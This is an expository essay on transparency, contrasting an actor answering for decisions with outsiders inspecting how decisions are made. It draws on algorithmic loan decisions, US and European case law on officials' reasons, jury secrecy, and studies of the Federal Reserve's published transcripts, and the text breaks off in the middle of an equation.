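# Transparency as answering for decisions and as inspecting how they are made

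## Two things people mean by transparency

Transparency means that those who make decisions are open with the people their decisions affect. The term is common in government, law, business and computing, and it covers two separate demands. Some people who call for transparency want accountability, which requires whoever decides to give reasons, answer questions and let others challenge the outcome. Others want inspection, which means seeing the process that produced the outcome, whether a committee's deliberation, a program's source code or the computations inside a neural network. Writers on AI ethics often list both. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) quotes the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who treats accountability as the need to explain and justify one's decisions to those one deals with, and transparency as the need to "describe, inspect and reproduce the mechanisms" by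 which an AI system decides.

### A refused loan

A woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank uses a statistical model to estimate the probability that she will repay, which is 0.73. The bank requires at least 0.80, so it refuses her.

She might now ask for the reasons for the refusal, proof that the bank had her details right, or a second look by a member of staff. She might also ask for the formula that turned her details into 0.73, or for the model itself, so that an expert of her choosing could run and examine it. The bank can give reasons and a second look while keeping the model closed, but handing over the formula or the model would let her inspect how the decision was made. Proof about her details falls in between, since the bank would have to show her its file on her but not its software.

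A model in this sense is a rule that turns facts about a person into a number. Each fact, such as her income or how much of her credit limit she uses, is called a feature. In the simplest models, every feature has a weight that determines how much it raises or lowers the number, and software sets the weights by fitting them to the records of past borrowers. The threshold is the minimum score for approval, and people at the bank choose it. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, treat that choice as an ethical one, because any threshold results in some wrong decisions. If the model's estimates are accurate on average, 73 of every 100 applicants with her score would have repaid, and the bank rejects all 100.

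In their notation, the bank lends if p̂(x̃) > τ, where x̃ is the bank's record of her true features x, p̂ is the fitted model's estimate of the true probability p, and τ is the threshold. The refusal can be wrong because the file contains somebody else's missed payment, or because the model misjudges people like her. It can also be wrong when the record and the estimate are both sound, since she may be one of the 73. Reading her file would reveal the other person's missed payment, but reading the model's weights would not.

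### Answering to a forum

Most writers on accountability start from Mark Bovens's definition in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007). Bovens, a scholar of public administration at Utrecht, wanted a test for whether an official or agency is accountable at all, so he defined accountability narrowly, as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct, and to explain and justify that conduct, particularly after a failure. The forum can then question the actor about whether the information is adequate or the conduct was legitimate. The forum passes judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

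Scholars have disputed whether that last element belongs in the definition. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of a penalty distinguishes being held to account from volunteering information. But he prefers the word "consequences" to "sanctions", because ombudsmen in many countries obtain redress without being able to punish anyone. The forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist, though it used to be the king. In 1085 William I required the landholders of England to render a count of what they possessed. The word "accountability" comes from that sort of bookkeeping, although authorities now answer to citizens.

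Publication alone does not meet this definition. Bovens sees open government and freedom of information as prerequisites because they give forums material to scrutinise, but they do not guarantee that any forum will do so. A bank that had only posted its model online would not yet have answered to anyone. People also use "accountable" to praise an official who behaves openly and fairly. Bovens's *Two Concepts of Accountability* calls this usage accountability as a virtue and distinguishes it from accountability as a mechanism. The second concept is more useful to the refused applicant because she can check whether the mechanism exists.

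In her case the actor is the bank. The model is a poor candidate, since it cannot be held to a duty to explain and no court can fine it. *Follow the Norm* (2026) starts from Bovens's definition and also takes up a 2020 adaptation by Maranke Wieringa, in which several actors answer for an AI system's design, use and outcomes. For the loan, these might include the firm that built the model and the agency that supplied the credit history, and each could blame the others. The forum might be a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. The applicant can question the bank, but on her own she can do little to punish it beyond taking her business elsewhere.

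Bovens described practices in which both sides already accept that the actor owes an explanation, which is often not the case with automated decisions. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, gives the example of residents who demand to know what chemicals a manufacturer is releasing into their water. The manufacturer refuses because no law requires it to tell them. Johnson thinks this case does involve accountability, even though a strict reading of the definition would exclude it, because such demands are one way new obligations come about. She treats accountability as a social practice that can be partly established, and argues that the debate about algorithms has focused on their opacity and neglected who the actors and forums are and what norms bind them.

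Answerability is the part of accountability that involves giving reasons and responding to questions. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* uses the term for the step in which an actor meets a requirement to give reasons. The political scientist Andreas Schedler, whom Johnson cites, pairs it with enforcement, the capacity to impose sanctions. For example, a bank that responds to complaints but has no regulator has answerability without enforcement.

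### What the bank's answer might contain

An explanation is an account of how or why a decision came about, while a justification is an account of why it is acceptable by some stated norm. *Record Sufficiency* (2026), a paper on what records of decisions should preserve, makes much the same distinction. Suppose the bank tells the applicant, truthfully, that her score suffered because many borrowers in her neighbourhood had defaulted. She now has an explanation, but whether the refusal is acceptable depends on a norm, perhaps a law against discrimination or the bank's own lending policy.

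The bank could also justify using the model without explaining the applicant's score. It could show that the model had predicted repayment well for thousands of earlier borrowers, and about equally well for men and women, but she still wouldn't know why she got 0.73. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, reserve the word "justification" for the wider question of whether to use the model on a whole population. They put the burden of proof on developers and decision-makers, because testing a model's reliability takes statistical expertise that ordinary applicants lack.

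Two further terms concern what she can do with an answer. Recourse is advice on getting a different decision next time, such as paying off the outstanding loan and applying again. Contestability is her ability to challenge the decision the bank has already made and have it corrected. According to Freiesleben and colleagues, recourse assumes that the refusal is right, while someone contesting it starts from the possibility that it is wrong and looks for evidence to overturn it.

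Advice about a second application carries little risk for the bank and may win it a customer, whereas evidence for a challenge could lead to a reversal or a lawsuit. Huang and Grote therefore describe recourse as cooperative and contestation as adversarial. They also point out that information useful for a challenge need not concern the model's internal logic. If the applicant learned that the model was highly uncertain about her case, she could argue for a review without knowing any of its weights. She would still need some kind of record. According to *Record Sufficiency*, nobody can contest a rule, an input or an authority that was never recorded, although a good record does not by itself give the applicant a right to contest or a procedure for doing so.

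### What there is to see, and what hides it

Openness about a system also varies in kind. Walmsley (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, calls some of it "outward", meaning it concerns the system's relations with developers, users and the media. A company needs little more than honesty to be open about the purposes and values behind its system, describe what the system can do, and tell customers that they are talking to a machine.

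"Functional" transparency, which concerns the inner workings, is harder, and Walmsley divides it again using a distinction from philosophy between a type (the general kind) and a token (the single instance). His example is COMPAS, a commercial program that some American courts consult for a score of how likely a defendant is to reoffend, computed from the answers to 137 questions. A prisoner who asks why the program gave him this score on this occasion is asking for token transparency. If he asks how the program generally weighs answers about housing against answers about education, he is asking for type transparency. Someone who knew the general weighting and the prisoner's answers could work out his score, but knowing why he got that score would not reveal the general weighting. Still, very high scores on a handful of key measures may be enough to explain his result, even if nobody can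 describe the whole system.

Several obstacles can stand between an outsider and the workings of a system. The sociologist Jenna Burrell sorted them in 2016 into three sources of opacity:

- Secrecy. The owner keeps the system closed, to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it. The company behind COMPAS treats its calculations this way.
- Lack of expertise. The code may be open, but most people cannot read code.
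- Complexity at scale. A model that a computer has fitted to a very large body of data may combine so many features, in such intricate ways, that its own engineers cannot follow how it reaches a result.

A court order can end secrecy, and a hired expert can make up for the applicant's lack of training, but neither helps much with complexity. Walmsley traces this complexity to a change in how people build software. In older AI programs, humans wrote the rules, so a competent reader of the code could work out the output. In machine learning, humans supply the data and the computer derives the rules, which may keep changing as more data arrive.

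### The dispute over looking inside

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known case against relying on inspection in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They reject the assumption that anyone who can see a system can therefore understand and govern it, and list ten limitations of transparency. Disclosure changes nothing if the people it exposes are too powerful to shame. An organisation can also hide what matters by releasing everything, as when a firm answers a request for records with hundreds of reams of paper. Even complete access may bring little understanding. Engineers whose image-recognition software failed on dark-skinned faces had the whole system open to them and still could not say exactly where the fault lay. And if a system keeps learning, inspection shows only how it worked at that moment. Ananny and Crawford would rather people looked across a system, at the institutions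 and practices around the code, than into it. They accept that holding a system to account may require access to its code, but deny that access is enough.

Data & Society's *Transparency ≠ Accountability*, adapted from remarks that the researcher danah boyd prepared for a European Parliament roundtable in 2016, gives an example from ordinary software. In 2011, a security flaw called Heartbleed entered OpenSSL, open code that hundreds of thousands of web servers depended on. The flaw went unnoticed for about two and a half years, even though many skilled programmers worked with the code and everyone agreed on what it should do. This is good evidence that public code can go unexamined, but weaker evidence against inspection itself, since an auditor with a specific brief might have done better than a crowd without one. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) draw roughly that lesson in *Transparent to whom?*.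 They argue that an organisation can share all its code and documentation without achieving any transparency if the relevant audience cannot understand them, so accountability needs a critical audience.

Walmsley tentatively proposes that contestability can stand in for functional transparency when nobody can understand a system's inner workings. A person can challenge a decision as mistaken or unfair without knowing how it was made. A human could review the output and hear the other side, as a judge might treat a COMPAS score as one piece of evidence among others. Developers could consult users about fairness while building the system, and use successful challenges as error signals in training. He concedes that human reviewers are slow and have biases of their own, and that feedback methods borrowed from music recommendation may not work where the parties want opposite things. He also does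 not want full openness everywhere, because applicants who know how a CV filter works can cheat it by typing "Oxford" in invisible white text, and because part of the point of machine learning is to find patterns that nobody had thought to look for.

Statistics can reveal discrimination against a group, but Walmsley notes that a single biased decision is harder to confirm, because the decider can usually defend it with some plausible argument. This makes it hard for an individual to contest a decision without seeing how it was made. If she says a bank's refusal was unfair, the bank supplies a respectable reason, and she cannot tell whether that reason affected the result.

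Defenders of inspection argue that reasons are empty if nobody can check them. Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, examine explanations that a separate algorithm generates after a model has decided. Many such explanations can fit the same decision, so a bank that expects a challenge can choose the one that suits it without the customer being able to tell. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) concludes that a summary after the fact cannot repair a system that was not designed for accountability, and that the reasoning itself must be open to examination. Bordt and colleagues are more guarded. They hold that anyone who uses an opaque model keeps considerable discretion, and that a society unwilling to grant it should forbid such models in favour of ones that people can interpret directly. Where opaque models remain,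 their acceptability depends on how well outsiders can examine and audit them.

The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bovens counts openness among the prerequisites of accountability, and no defender of inspection thinks that publishing a model will by itself bring its owner before a court. They disagree mainly about what a forum needs to tell a true answer from a convenient one. Without inspecting the model's weights, it could check the bank's reasons against the applicant's file, submit altered applications and watch the result, or compare refusals across groups of customers. Those methods may catch most problems, or they may miss the most important ones. The practical question for banks, ministries and AI developers is therefore when answering for decisions can replace inspection, when inspection can replace answering, and when each is of little use without the other.

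## How courts make officials give reasons without examining their thoughts

Long before agencies used computers to settle claims, American judges had to decide how far a court may look into an official's decision. Under the compromise they worked out, an official gives reasons when he decides, and a court compares those reasons with the papers he had before him. Lawyers normally may not question him about his thinking.

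### The Secretary in the witness box

The bar on questioning officials comes from a dispute over fees for selling livestock. In 1933 the Secretary of Agriculture set maximum rates for the agencies that handled sales at the Kansas City stockyards. The agencies sued, and a court held the money they charged above those rates, more than half a million dollars. In 1938 the Supreme Court struck down the order because of procedural faults. The Secretary reopened the case and in 1939 set the same rates again for the years in dispute. This time the trial court let the agencies call him as a witness. Their lawyers asked whom he had consulted and how he had studied a record of 1,340 printed pages and thousands of pages of exhibits. They emphasised that he had disregarded a memorandum, favourable to the agencies, by one of his own officials.

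In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), the Supreme Court ruled that the Secretary of Agriculture, who had been questioned about how he reached a decision, "should never have been subjected to this examination". Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that the Secretary had been doing much the same job as a judge, and that a judge may not be cross-examined about how he arrived at a judgment because that would destroy judicial responsibility.

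A court could still look into what hearing the agencies had received, but not into how the Secretary had weighed the evidence. At an earlier stage, the Supreme Court had let the agencies try to prove that they had never had a proper hearing, and the Secretary and several assistants gave evidence on that point.

Even after the ruling, the justices could argue without the Secretary's testimony about whether he meant what he wrote. Justice Owen Roberts, dissenting, pointed out that the new order repeated almost every cost finding in the old one, down to the fourth decimal place, although the agencies' costs had risen. He thought the Secretary had plainly ignored the change. The majority read the same papers and concluded that the Secretary had considered the change but given it little weight because he believed the market was overstaffed.

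### Standing by the stated grounds

When officials do not testify about their decisions, much depends on the reasons they wrote down. In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Supreme Court settled how strictly officials are held to those reasons. The managers of a holding company had paid about $328,000 for 12,407 of its preferred shares while the Commission was considering their plans to reorganise it. Those shares would have become new shares with a book value of about $1.16 million. The Commission found no fraud, but made the managers give up the shares at cost plus 4 per cent interest because it wrongly believed that courts had already forbidden managers in this position to trade.

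The Commission's lawyers then made a better argument to the Supreme Court, that the Commission's long experience of reorganisations justified a strict rule. Frankfurter, writing for the majority again, accepted that the Commission might have the power to make such a rule. But the Commission had not relied on that power when it made its decision, so the Court sent the case back.

Judges are less strict with Congress and with one another than with agencies. Stack (2007) notes in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment that was right for the wrong reason. Frankfurter explained the stricter rule for agencies by saying that Congress had entrusted the policy judgement in Chenery to the Commission alone. If judges supplied the missing reason, they would be taking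 over the Commission's role, just as they would take over a jury's role by deciding a question of fact that belonged to it.

Justice Hugo Black, in dissent, thought the majority was merely asking the Commission to use more words. He was partly right, since the Commission rewrote its reasons and reached the same result, which the Supreme Court upheld in 1947. But the Commission now had to defend the policy as its own instead of attributing it to the courts, as it had before. In the terms used for the bank loan, a justification counts only if it is also the explanation the decider gave at the time. *Chenery* does not establish how a court can find out whether that explanation was true.

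In the next case, an official had given no explanation at all. The state wanted to run a six-lane motorway through Overton Park, a 342-acre park in Memphis, destroying 26 acres and cutting off the zoo. Federal law allowed money for such a road only if no "feasible and prudent" alternative existed. The Secretary of Transportation approved the route in 1968 and the design in 1969, but did not say either time why the alternatives would not do. When local residents and conservation groups sued, the government produced sworn statements, written for the lawsuit, that the decision had been sound. The lower courts accepted these statements and refused to let the objectors question a former highway administrator, relying on the rule against probing officials' minds.

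In *Citizens To Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), the Supreme Court reversed. It called the sworn statements rationalisations after the fact and ordered the trial court to review everything that had been before the Secretary when he decided. If those papers did not reveal his reasons, the trial court could make the officials testify. When an official had made findings at the time of a decision, challengers would need "a strong showing of bad faith or improper behavior" before the court could require such testimony. The Secretary had made no findings, so questioning the officials might be the only way to review his decision.

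That gives officials a motive to write their reasons down, since doing so protects them from having to testify. The Court also allowed the Secretary to write his findings late, but told the trial judge to treat them critically.

### A contrived reason

For decades, courts rarely used the exception for bad faith. Then, in March 2018, Wilbur Ross, the Secretary of Commerce, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the data to help it enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. States, cities and campaign groups sued, fearing that households with non-citizens would not respond and that their areas would lose federal money and seats in Congress as a result.

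The government handed over the papers behind the decision. Soon afterwards, at the Department of Justice's urging, it added a second memorandum. In it, Ross disclosed that he had been considering the question since early 2017 and that his department had asked whether Justice would make the request. The challengers argued that the file must be incomplete. The judge found that it was, and the government did not contest the finding and agreed to add more than 12,000 pages of internal material.

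Those pages did not match the announcement. Ross had begun working to restore the question about a week after taking office, and nothing suggested that he had voting rights in mind. His policy director did not know why Ross wanted the question but saw it as his job to "find the best rationale". The director first sought a request from the Department of Homeland Security and from an immigration office, neither of which enforces the Voting Rights Act. The Justice Department's civil rights lawyers expressed interest only after Ross himself had contacted the Attorney General. Their letter drew heavily on material from Ross's staff and advisers. When the Census Bureau offered to discuss other ways of getting the data, the Justice Department declined.

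In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), one Supreme Court majority held that Ross's decision was reasonable on the evidence before him. A different majority, of five to four, held that his only stated reason "seems to have been contrived" and sent the matter back to his department. Chief Justice John Roberts was the only member of both majorities, according to the Court's summary of the votes. The Court said that officials may come to a decision with firm preferences, and that a court may not reject a stated reason merely because the official also had unstated ones. But it said that accepting an invented reason would make judicial review "an empty ritual". Five days later, the Justice Department announced that the census would not include the question, according to the Congressional Research Service's Legal Sidebar (2019).

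Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting with two colleagues, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's action solely because it doubted the sincerity of an otherwise adequate reason. He wrote that opponents of any policy can allege bad motives, and that courts would face endless demands for documents. His worry is fair, though the evidence here was much stronger than the usual accusation. A more serious weakness seems to be that the Court relied on what Ross had recorded and disclosed. Ross's decision would have survived if the judges had seen only his first memorandum and the evidence attached to it, and they saw the rest because his second memorandum cast doubt on the first. An official who wrote less down, or who never filed a second memorandum, might well have succeeded.

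### Why judges stop at the record

Judges have given several reasons for not examining officials' thoughts. In *Morgan* and the census case, the reason was the separation of powers. Agencies belong to the executive branch, and the Supreme Court regards inquiry into executive motives as a "substantial intrusion" on that branch. If judges could question a minister about every step of his thinking, they might end up making his decisions.

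Another reason is candour, because advisers who expect the public to read their advice may tailor it to them. The best-known statement of this argument is in *United States v. Nixon* (1974). The Supreme Court accepted that a president needs frank private advice, but still ordered Richard Nixon to hand over his tapes because they were needed for a criminal trial. The argument is a prediction about how people behave when observed, and the judges in these cases relied on experience rather than data.

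Workload is another reason for courts not to examine officials' thoughts. In the stockyards case, the Supreme Court warned that going through the whole record again would turn a contest before the Secretary into one before the courts. Questioning officials may also reveal little. In *Overton Park*, Justice Harry Blackmun pointed out that several officials in two departments had made the decisions over more than a decade, so there was no single decision-maker whose thinking a court could examine. Even where there is one, an official who invented a reason has a strong incentive to repeat it under oath.

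Even in ordinary cases, judges look beyond an official's reasons and check them against the record, meaning the reports, letters and data the official had at the time. This is a limited form of inspection, and the agency controls much of it because it assembles the record. The exception for bad faith also lets a court order the agency to produce its internal papers when the record looks wrong. Challengers first need some sign that it is wrong, which may be hard to find without seeing those papers.

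### Before the benefits stop

Unlike the cases so far, which concern what an official owes a court, the constitutional guarantee of due process concerns what he owes the person affected by his decision. Here too, judges have mainly emphasized answering for the decision. In the late 1960s, New York City could end someone's welfare payments after sending a letter with reasons and allowing seven days for a written reply. The recipient could not speak to the person who made the final decision or question witnesses until the payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus, one of the twenty people who sued, had lost his payments for refusing treatment for drug addiction, though he said he did not use drugs.

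The Supreme Court's *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) required a hearing before welfare payments were stopped. The city had to give recipients notice with detailed reasons and let them present their case in person, cross-examine hostile witnesses and bring their own lawyer. The decision-maker had to be impartial and rely only on the legal rules and the evidence at the hearing. To show this, he had to state his reasons and indicate the evidence behind them, though he did not have to write a full opinion. Recipients could therefore see the evidence without anyone questioning the decision-maker about his thinking. Justice Black dissented, objecting that the government would have to keep paying people it had never owed anything.

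The Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) turned this sort of weighing into a general test, which courts still use. They consider:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly deprive someone of it, and the probable value of further safeguards;
- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968. In 1972 a state agency sent him a questionnaire, obtained reports from his doctor and a psychiatric consultant, and told him by letter that he no longer seemed to be disabled. He disputed this in writing and lost the payments. He could have had a hearing afterwards, but only after waiting more than a year. The Court held that these procedures were enough, even without a hearing before the payments stopped. Disability benefits did not depend on poverty, so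 losing them was less likely to leave a person destitute. The decision turned mainly on medical reports, where a witness's honesty seldom matters, and claimants could read their files and reply. Giving everyone a hearing beforehand would also have cost money, both for the hearings and for benefits paid in the meantime to people who turned out to be ineligible. The Court admitted that the hardship for someone wrongly cut off might be significant.

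The test can be illustrated with a state that stops food benefits for anyone whose details match a list of wanted felons. Michigan did something close to this. *Contestability*, a set of lecture slides by the Columbia computer scientist Bellovin, describes how the state refused assistance to Walter Barry and others because a database wrongly showed warrants against them. A federal appeals court ruled in their favor in 2016.

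The private interest is food for people who have little else, which is closer to *Goldberg* than to Eldridge's case. The risk of error depends on how often the list confuses two people. Suppose the state cuts off 10,000 people a year, 400 of them because it mistook them for someone else. A letter that names the warrant and allows time to reply might prevent 300 of those mistakes. At $10 a letter, that comes to $100,000, or about $333 for each mistake prevented. Suppose a full hearing for all 10,000 would cost $200 each and prevent another 50 mistakes. That comes to $40,000 for each additional mistake prevented, and a court might well refuse to require the hearings. The Supreme Court did not put figures on its factors in this way, and money is a poor measure of going hungry, but the reasoning is similar.

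The wrongly matched person can clear her name once she knows which warrant the state matched her to. The figure of 400 is harder to get, because one claimant cannot know how often the list is wrong. That rate matters because the Supreme Court said that due process depends on the risk of error in "the generality of cases". The agency or an auditor with access to its files could find it out. So a court may need to know something about the whole system before it can decide how fully the state must answer to an individual. Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* points out that the same constitutional duty applies when software makes the decision. A notice that nobody can understand does not satisfy that duty.

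### Duties to give reasons in Europe

European Union law imposes a broader duty to give reasons. Article 296 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union requires legal acts, including legislation and individual decisions, to state the reasons on which they are based. The US Congress has no comparable general duty. The Court of Justice requires reasons clear enough for the people affected to understand the measure and for judges to review it, and it can annul a measure that lacks them.

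It also checks whether evidence supports the reasons. In 2013 it ruled for Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman whose assets the EU had frozen on suspicion that he supported al-Qaeda. The authorities had given him a summary of reasons, and the judges found several of them detailed enough. But the authorities also needed evidence for at least one reason that was sufficient to justify the freeze, and they had produced none. As in *Overton Park*, the judges wanted to see the basis for the decision and did not examine the officials' state of mind.

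English law has no general duty to give reasons, but statutes often impose one, and judges do so where fairness requires it. In *Doody* (1993), the House of Lords held that the Home Secretary had to tell prisoners serving life sentences why he had departed from the minimum term that judges recommended. Without reasons, a prisoner could hardly tell whether the decision contained an error worth challenging. Under *South Bucks v. Porter* (2004), a planning case, adequate reasons can be brief, but they must be intelligible and deal with the main points in dispute, and a challenger must show that any gap caused real prejudice.

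English judges, like American ones, distrust reasons given after a decision. In *Ermakov* (1995), a London council wrote to a homeless family with one reason for refusing to house them, then gave the court a different one. The Court of Appeal would not let the council replace its original reason and quashed the decision. The three systems differ over when officials must give reasons, but courts in all three review the written reasons and seldom ask what the official was thinking.

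### The jury

Juries are a hard case both for the view that people with power must give reasons for their decisions and for the view that others must be able to inspect how they decide. Twelve people can send a defendant to prison for life without explaining why, and nobody may watch them deliberate. In England, a juror who reveals what the others said usually commits a crime. American federal courts do not let jurors testify about their deliberations when someone challenges a verdict, with a few exceptions, such as for outside influence. In *Tanner v. United States* (1987), the Supreme Court applied this rule to exclude claims that jurors in a fraud trial had drunk at lunch, taken drugs and slept through the afternoons. The majority feared that jurors would stop speaking freely if the losing side could question them later.

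One defence of letting juries decide without giving reasons is that almost everything outside the jury room is open. The public hears the evidence, the judge explains the law to the jurors in court, and an appeal court can overturn a conviction that no reasonable jury could have reached. Jurors also have no stake in the result, and their role ends with the trial. A bank or a benefits agency, by contrast, decides thousands of cases by one method, so a hidden fault recurs, and it may gain from the errors. The jury is therefore a weak argument for letting such an institution withhold its reasons.

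Judges allow some inquiry even into jury deliberations. In *Peña-Rodriguez v. Colorado* (2017), two jurors reported that a third had argued for conviction because the defendant was Mexican. The Supreme Court held that a trial court may look into deliberations when a juror clearly relied on racial prejudice, an exception much like the one for officials who act in bad faith.

In *Taxquet v. Belgium* (2010), the European Court of Human Rights held that juries need not give reasons, but that a convicted person must be able to understand the verdict. A Belgian jury had convicted Richard Taxquet of taking part in the murder of a politician after answering 32 yes-or-no questions, only four of which concerned him. The court found that those four answers did not allow him to understand the verdict. Belgium had already changed its law by then, and its assize courts now write down the main reasons for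 a verdict while keeping the jurors' discussion secret.

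## What happens when deliberation itself is observed

The judges who protected officials' private discussions assumed that people speak less frankly when outsiders can listen. If they were right, the public at an open meeting sees a different discussion from the one that would have happened in private. Economists have worked out conditions under which this makes decisions worse, and an accident at the US Federal Reserve let them look for the effect in a committee that makes important decisions.

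### Publishing the reasons or opening the room

The political scientist Jane Mansbridge distinguishes transparency in rationale from transparency in process. An official provides transparency in rationale by publishing the reasons for a decision and the facts behind them, and transparency in process by letting outsiders watch the deliberation, for example by opening a committee's meetings.

In *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation*, Mansbridge favours published reasons over open meetings when trust in the official is justified. She contrasts two ways for voters to get what they want from a politician. If they expect the politician's interests to conflict with theirs, they can monitor her and threaten to remove her. Alternatively, they can choose someone who already shares their aims and leave her to pursue them. A politician chosen this way should still explain what she did and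 why, and be ready to discuss it, but voters have less need to watch her at work. Watching also takes effort, signals distrust to a well-motivated politician, and discourages colleagues from suggesting half-formed ideas or making concessions.

It is hard to know when trust is justified, because the published reasons come from the person whose honesty is in question. Wilbur Ross published a rationale for the census question, and only his department's internal papers showed that it was contrived. Mansbridge accepts that real relationships always mix the two models. Customers have little basis for trusting the bank that refused the loan, because they did not choose it for sharing their aims and it may profit from wrongly refusing some of them.

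### Why an expert might ignore good evidence

Mansbridge's argument concerns people who want to do the right thing, while the economist Andrea Prat studied how observation affects experts who want to look competent. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat 2002, published in the *American Economic Review* in 2005) distinguishes information about what an expert did from information about how it turned out. Prat found that information about what the expert did can hurt the expert's employer.

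A small example with invented numbers shows how. A minister asks an expert at each meeting whether to hold interest rates or cut them. Holding is right 65 per cent of the time. Half of all experts are able, and their private evidence always points to the right answer. The rest are mediocre alarmists, whose evidence points to a cut four times in five whatever the truth. Experts do not know which sort they are, and they care only about the probability that the minister assigns to their being able. Over 2,000 meetings, half of them with able experts, the evidence would fall out like this:

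| Evidence points to | Right answer | Meetings with able experts | Meetings with mediocre experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Hold | 650 | 130 |
| Hold | Cut | 0 | 70 |
| Cut | Cut | 350 | 280 |
| Cut | Hold | 0 | 520 |

Evidence for a cut appears in 1,150 meetings, and a cut is right in 630 of them (54.8 per cent). The minister therefore wants experts to follow their evidence, because they would then be right in 1,410 meetings, compared with 1,300 if they always recommended holding.

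Suppose the minister learns only whether the advice turned out right, and expects experts to follow their evidence. After a success he puts the chance that the expert is able at 1,000 in 1,410, or 0.709. After a failure he puts it at zero, because able experts never fail. If an expert's evidence points to a cut, her expected reputation is 0.548 × 0.709 = 0.39 if she recommends cutting and 0.452 × 0.709 = 0.32 if she recommends holding. She therefore recommends the cut, which is what the minister wants.

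If the minister also sees the recommendation, a correct cut impresses him less than a correct hold, because alarmists often recommend cuts. The chance that the expert is able is 350 in 630, or 0.556, after a correct cut, and 650 in 780, or 0.833, after a correct hold. An expert with evidence for a cut can now expect 0.548 × 0.556 = 0.30 from recommending it and 0.452 × 0.833 = 0.38 from recommending a hold. She therefore ignores her evidence and recommends a hold, as an able expert usually would. Once every expert reasons this way, they all recommend holding, and the success rate falls from 70.5 to 65 per cent. The minister can also no longer tell able experts from mediocre ones. Prat identifies both harms, worse decisions and worse sorting of experts.

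The temptation is much stronger if the minister sees the recommendation but never learns the result. Recommending a cut then leads to a reputation of 0.30, while recommending a hold leads to 0.76. Observing actions is safer when results are also known, which fits Prat's finding that the two kinds of information complement each other.

The harm depends on several assumptions. In this example, it arises because the alarmists' errors are lopsided. If mediocre experts' evidence were no better than a coin toss, a correct cut and a correct hold would be equally impressive, and seeing the recommendation would do no harm. Prat's general condition also concerns the structure of the expert's private signals. An expert who cares about the decision itself may also resist the pressure to conform, but in this example she would have to value a right decision about three-quarters as much as raising the minister's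 estimate of her from zero to certainty. Experts who know how able they are may contradict expectations to appear clever. In this model, being watched does not make experts work harder, although it does in other models of career incentives.

Prat applied the theory to fund management, noting in a 2004 version of the paper that it is consistent with evidence that mutual funds systematically outperform pension funds, a finding that had puzzled researchers. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the two kinds of fund differ in many other ways.

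### The tapes at the Federal Reserve

The Federal Open Market Committee sets US interest rates. Its nineteen members are the seven governors in Washington and the twelve presidents of the regional Federal Reserve banks, though only twelve vote at any meeting. From the 1970s, staff recorded the meetings to help them write minutes. They also typed up the recordings and kept copies, while members believed the tapes were simply erased. Most members learned of the copies in October 1993, while a congressman was pressing the Fed to be more open. The Fed soon agreed to publish the old transcripts after a five-year delay, and members assumed that their future remarks would be published too.

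Alan Greenspan, the Fed's chairman, had warned Congress that publication would leave "a sterile set of bland pronouncements". James Madison had similarly argued that secrecy was essential to the success of the convention that drafted the US Constitution. But the Fed's archive now covered both the years when speakers thought nobody would read their discussions and the years after they learned that somebody would.

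In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), Meade and Stasavage compared the two periods, using meetings from 1989 to 1997. Greenspan opened the policy discussion with a proposal and the others responded, so the researchers could record who disagreed aloud. Official votes understated this disagreement. In *The FOMC* (2005), Meade reported that voting members disagreed with Greenspan's proposed interest rate in 28 per cent of their responses, but later corrected the figure to 11.8 per cent. Even the corrected figure is higher than the 7.5 per cent of formal votes that went against him.

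Meade and Stasavage found that members were less likely to disagree aloud after 1993, even after allowing for economic conditions and the Fed's inflation forecasts. *How committees of experts interact with the outside world* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2007) gives raw counts from Meade's data, leaving out 1993. Voting members disagreed aloud with Greenspan in 48 of 325 responses before the change and 27 of 320 after it, a fall from about 15 to 8 per cent.

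Votes served as a check, since the Fed had always published them and releasing transcripts should not have affected them. Meade and Stasavage report no effect. Yet Swank and colleagues count a fall in formal dissents from 35 to 13, proportionally larger than the fall in spoken dissents. Both findings can be right if changes in the economy explain the fall in dissenting votes. But those changes may also have made members agree with Greenspan aloud more often, so the conclusion about speech depends heavily on how well the statistical controls capture them.

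### Better prepared and less argumentative

A simple before-and-after comparison also misses any benefit. Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018) went back to the transcripts to look for one. Their paper, *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, distinguishes a discipline effect, in which members prepare harder because others will judge them, from a conformity effect, in which they avoid standing out. The researchers expected to see these effects in different parts of the meeting. Members first report on the economy, usually from prepared notes, and later debate interest rates, when they have to react to the chairman's proposal.

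The researchers counted words, questions, separate statements and numbers. They also used a topic model, a program that groups words that tend to occur together into themes and estimates how much of each person's speech belongs to each theme. In the policy debate after 1993, the average member spoke 30 per cent more words but made 16 per cent fewer statements and asked 29 per cent fewer questions. Members used many more numbers in both parts of the meeting. So the talk became more scripted, much as Greenspan had predicted.

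Other things changed in the 1990s too, including the Fed's own practice of lightly editing the transcripts. To separate the effect of publication from these, Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with older hands at the same meetings. Newcomers have more reputation to build, so publication should affect them more. The researchers estimated

y_it = α_i + δ_t + η·E_it + φ·(T_t × E_it) + ε_it,

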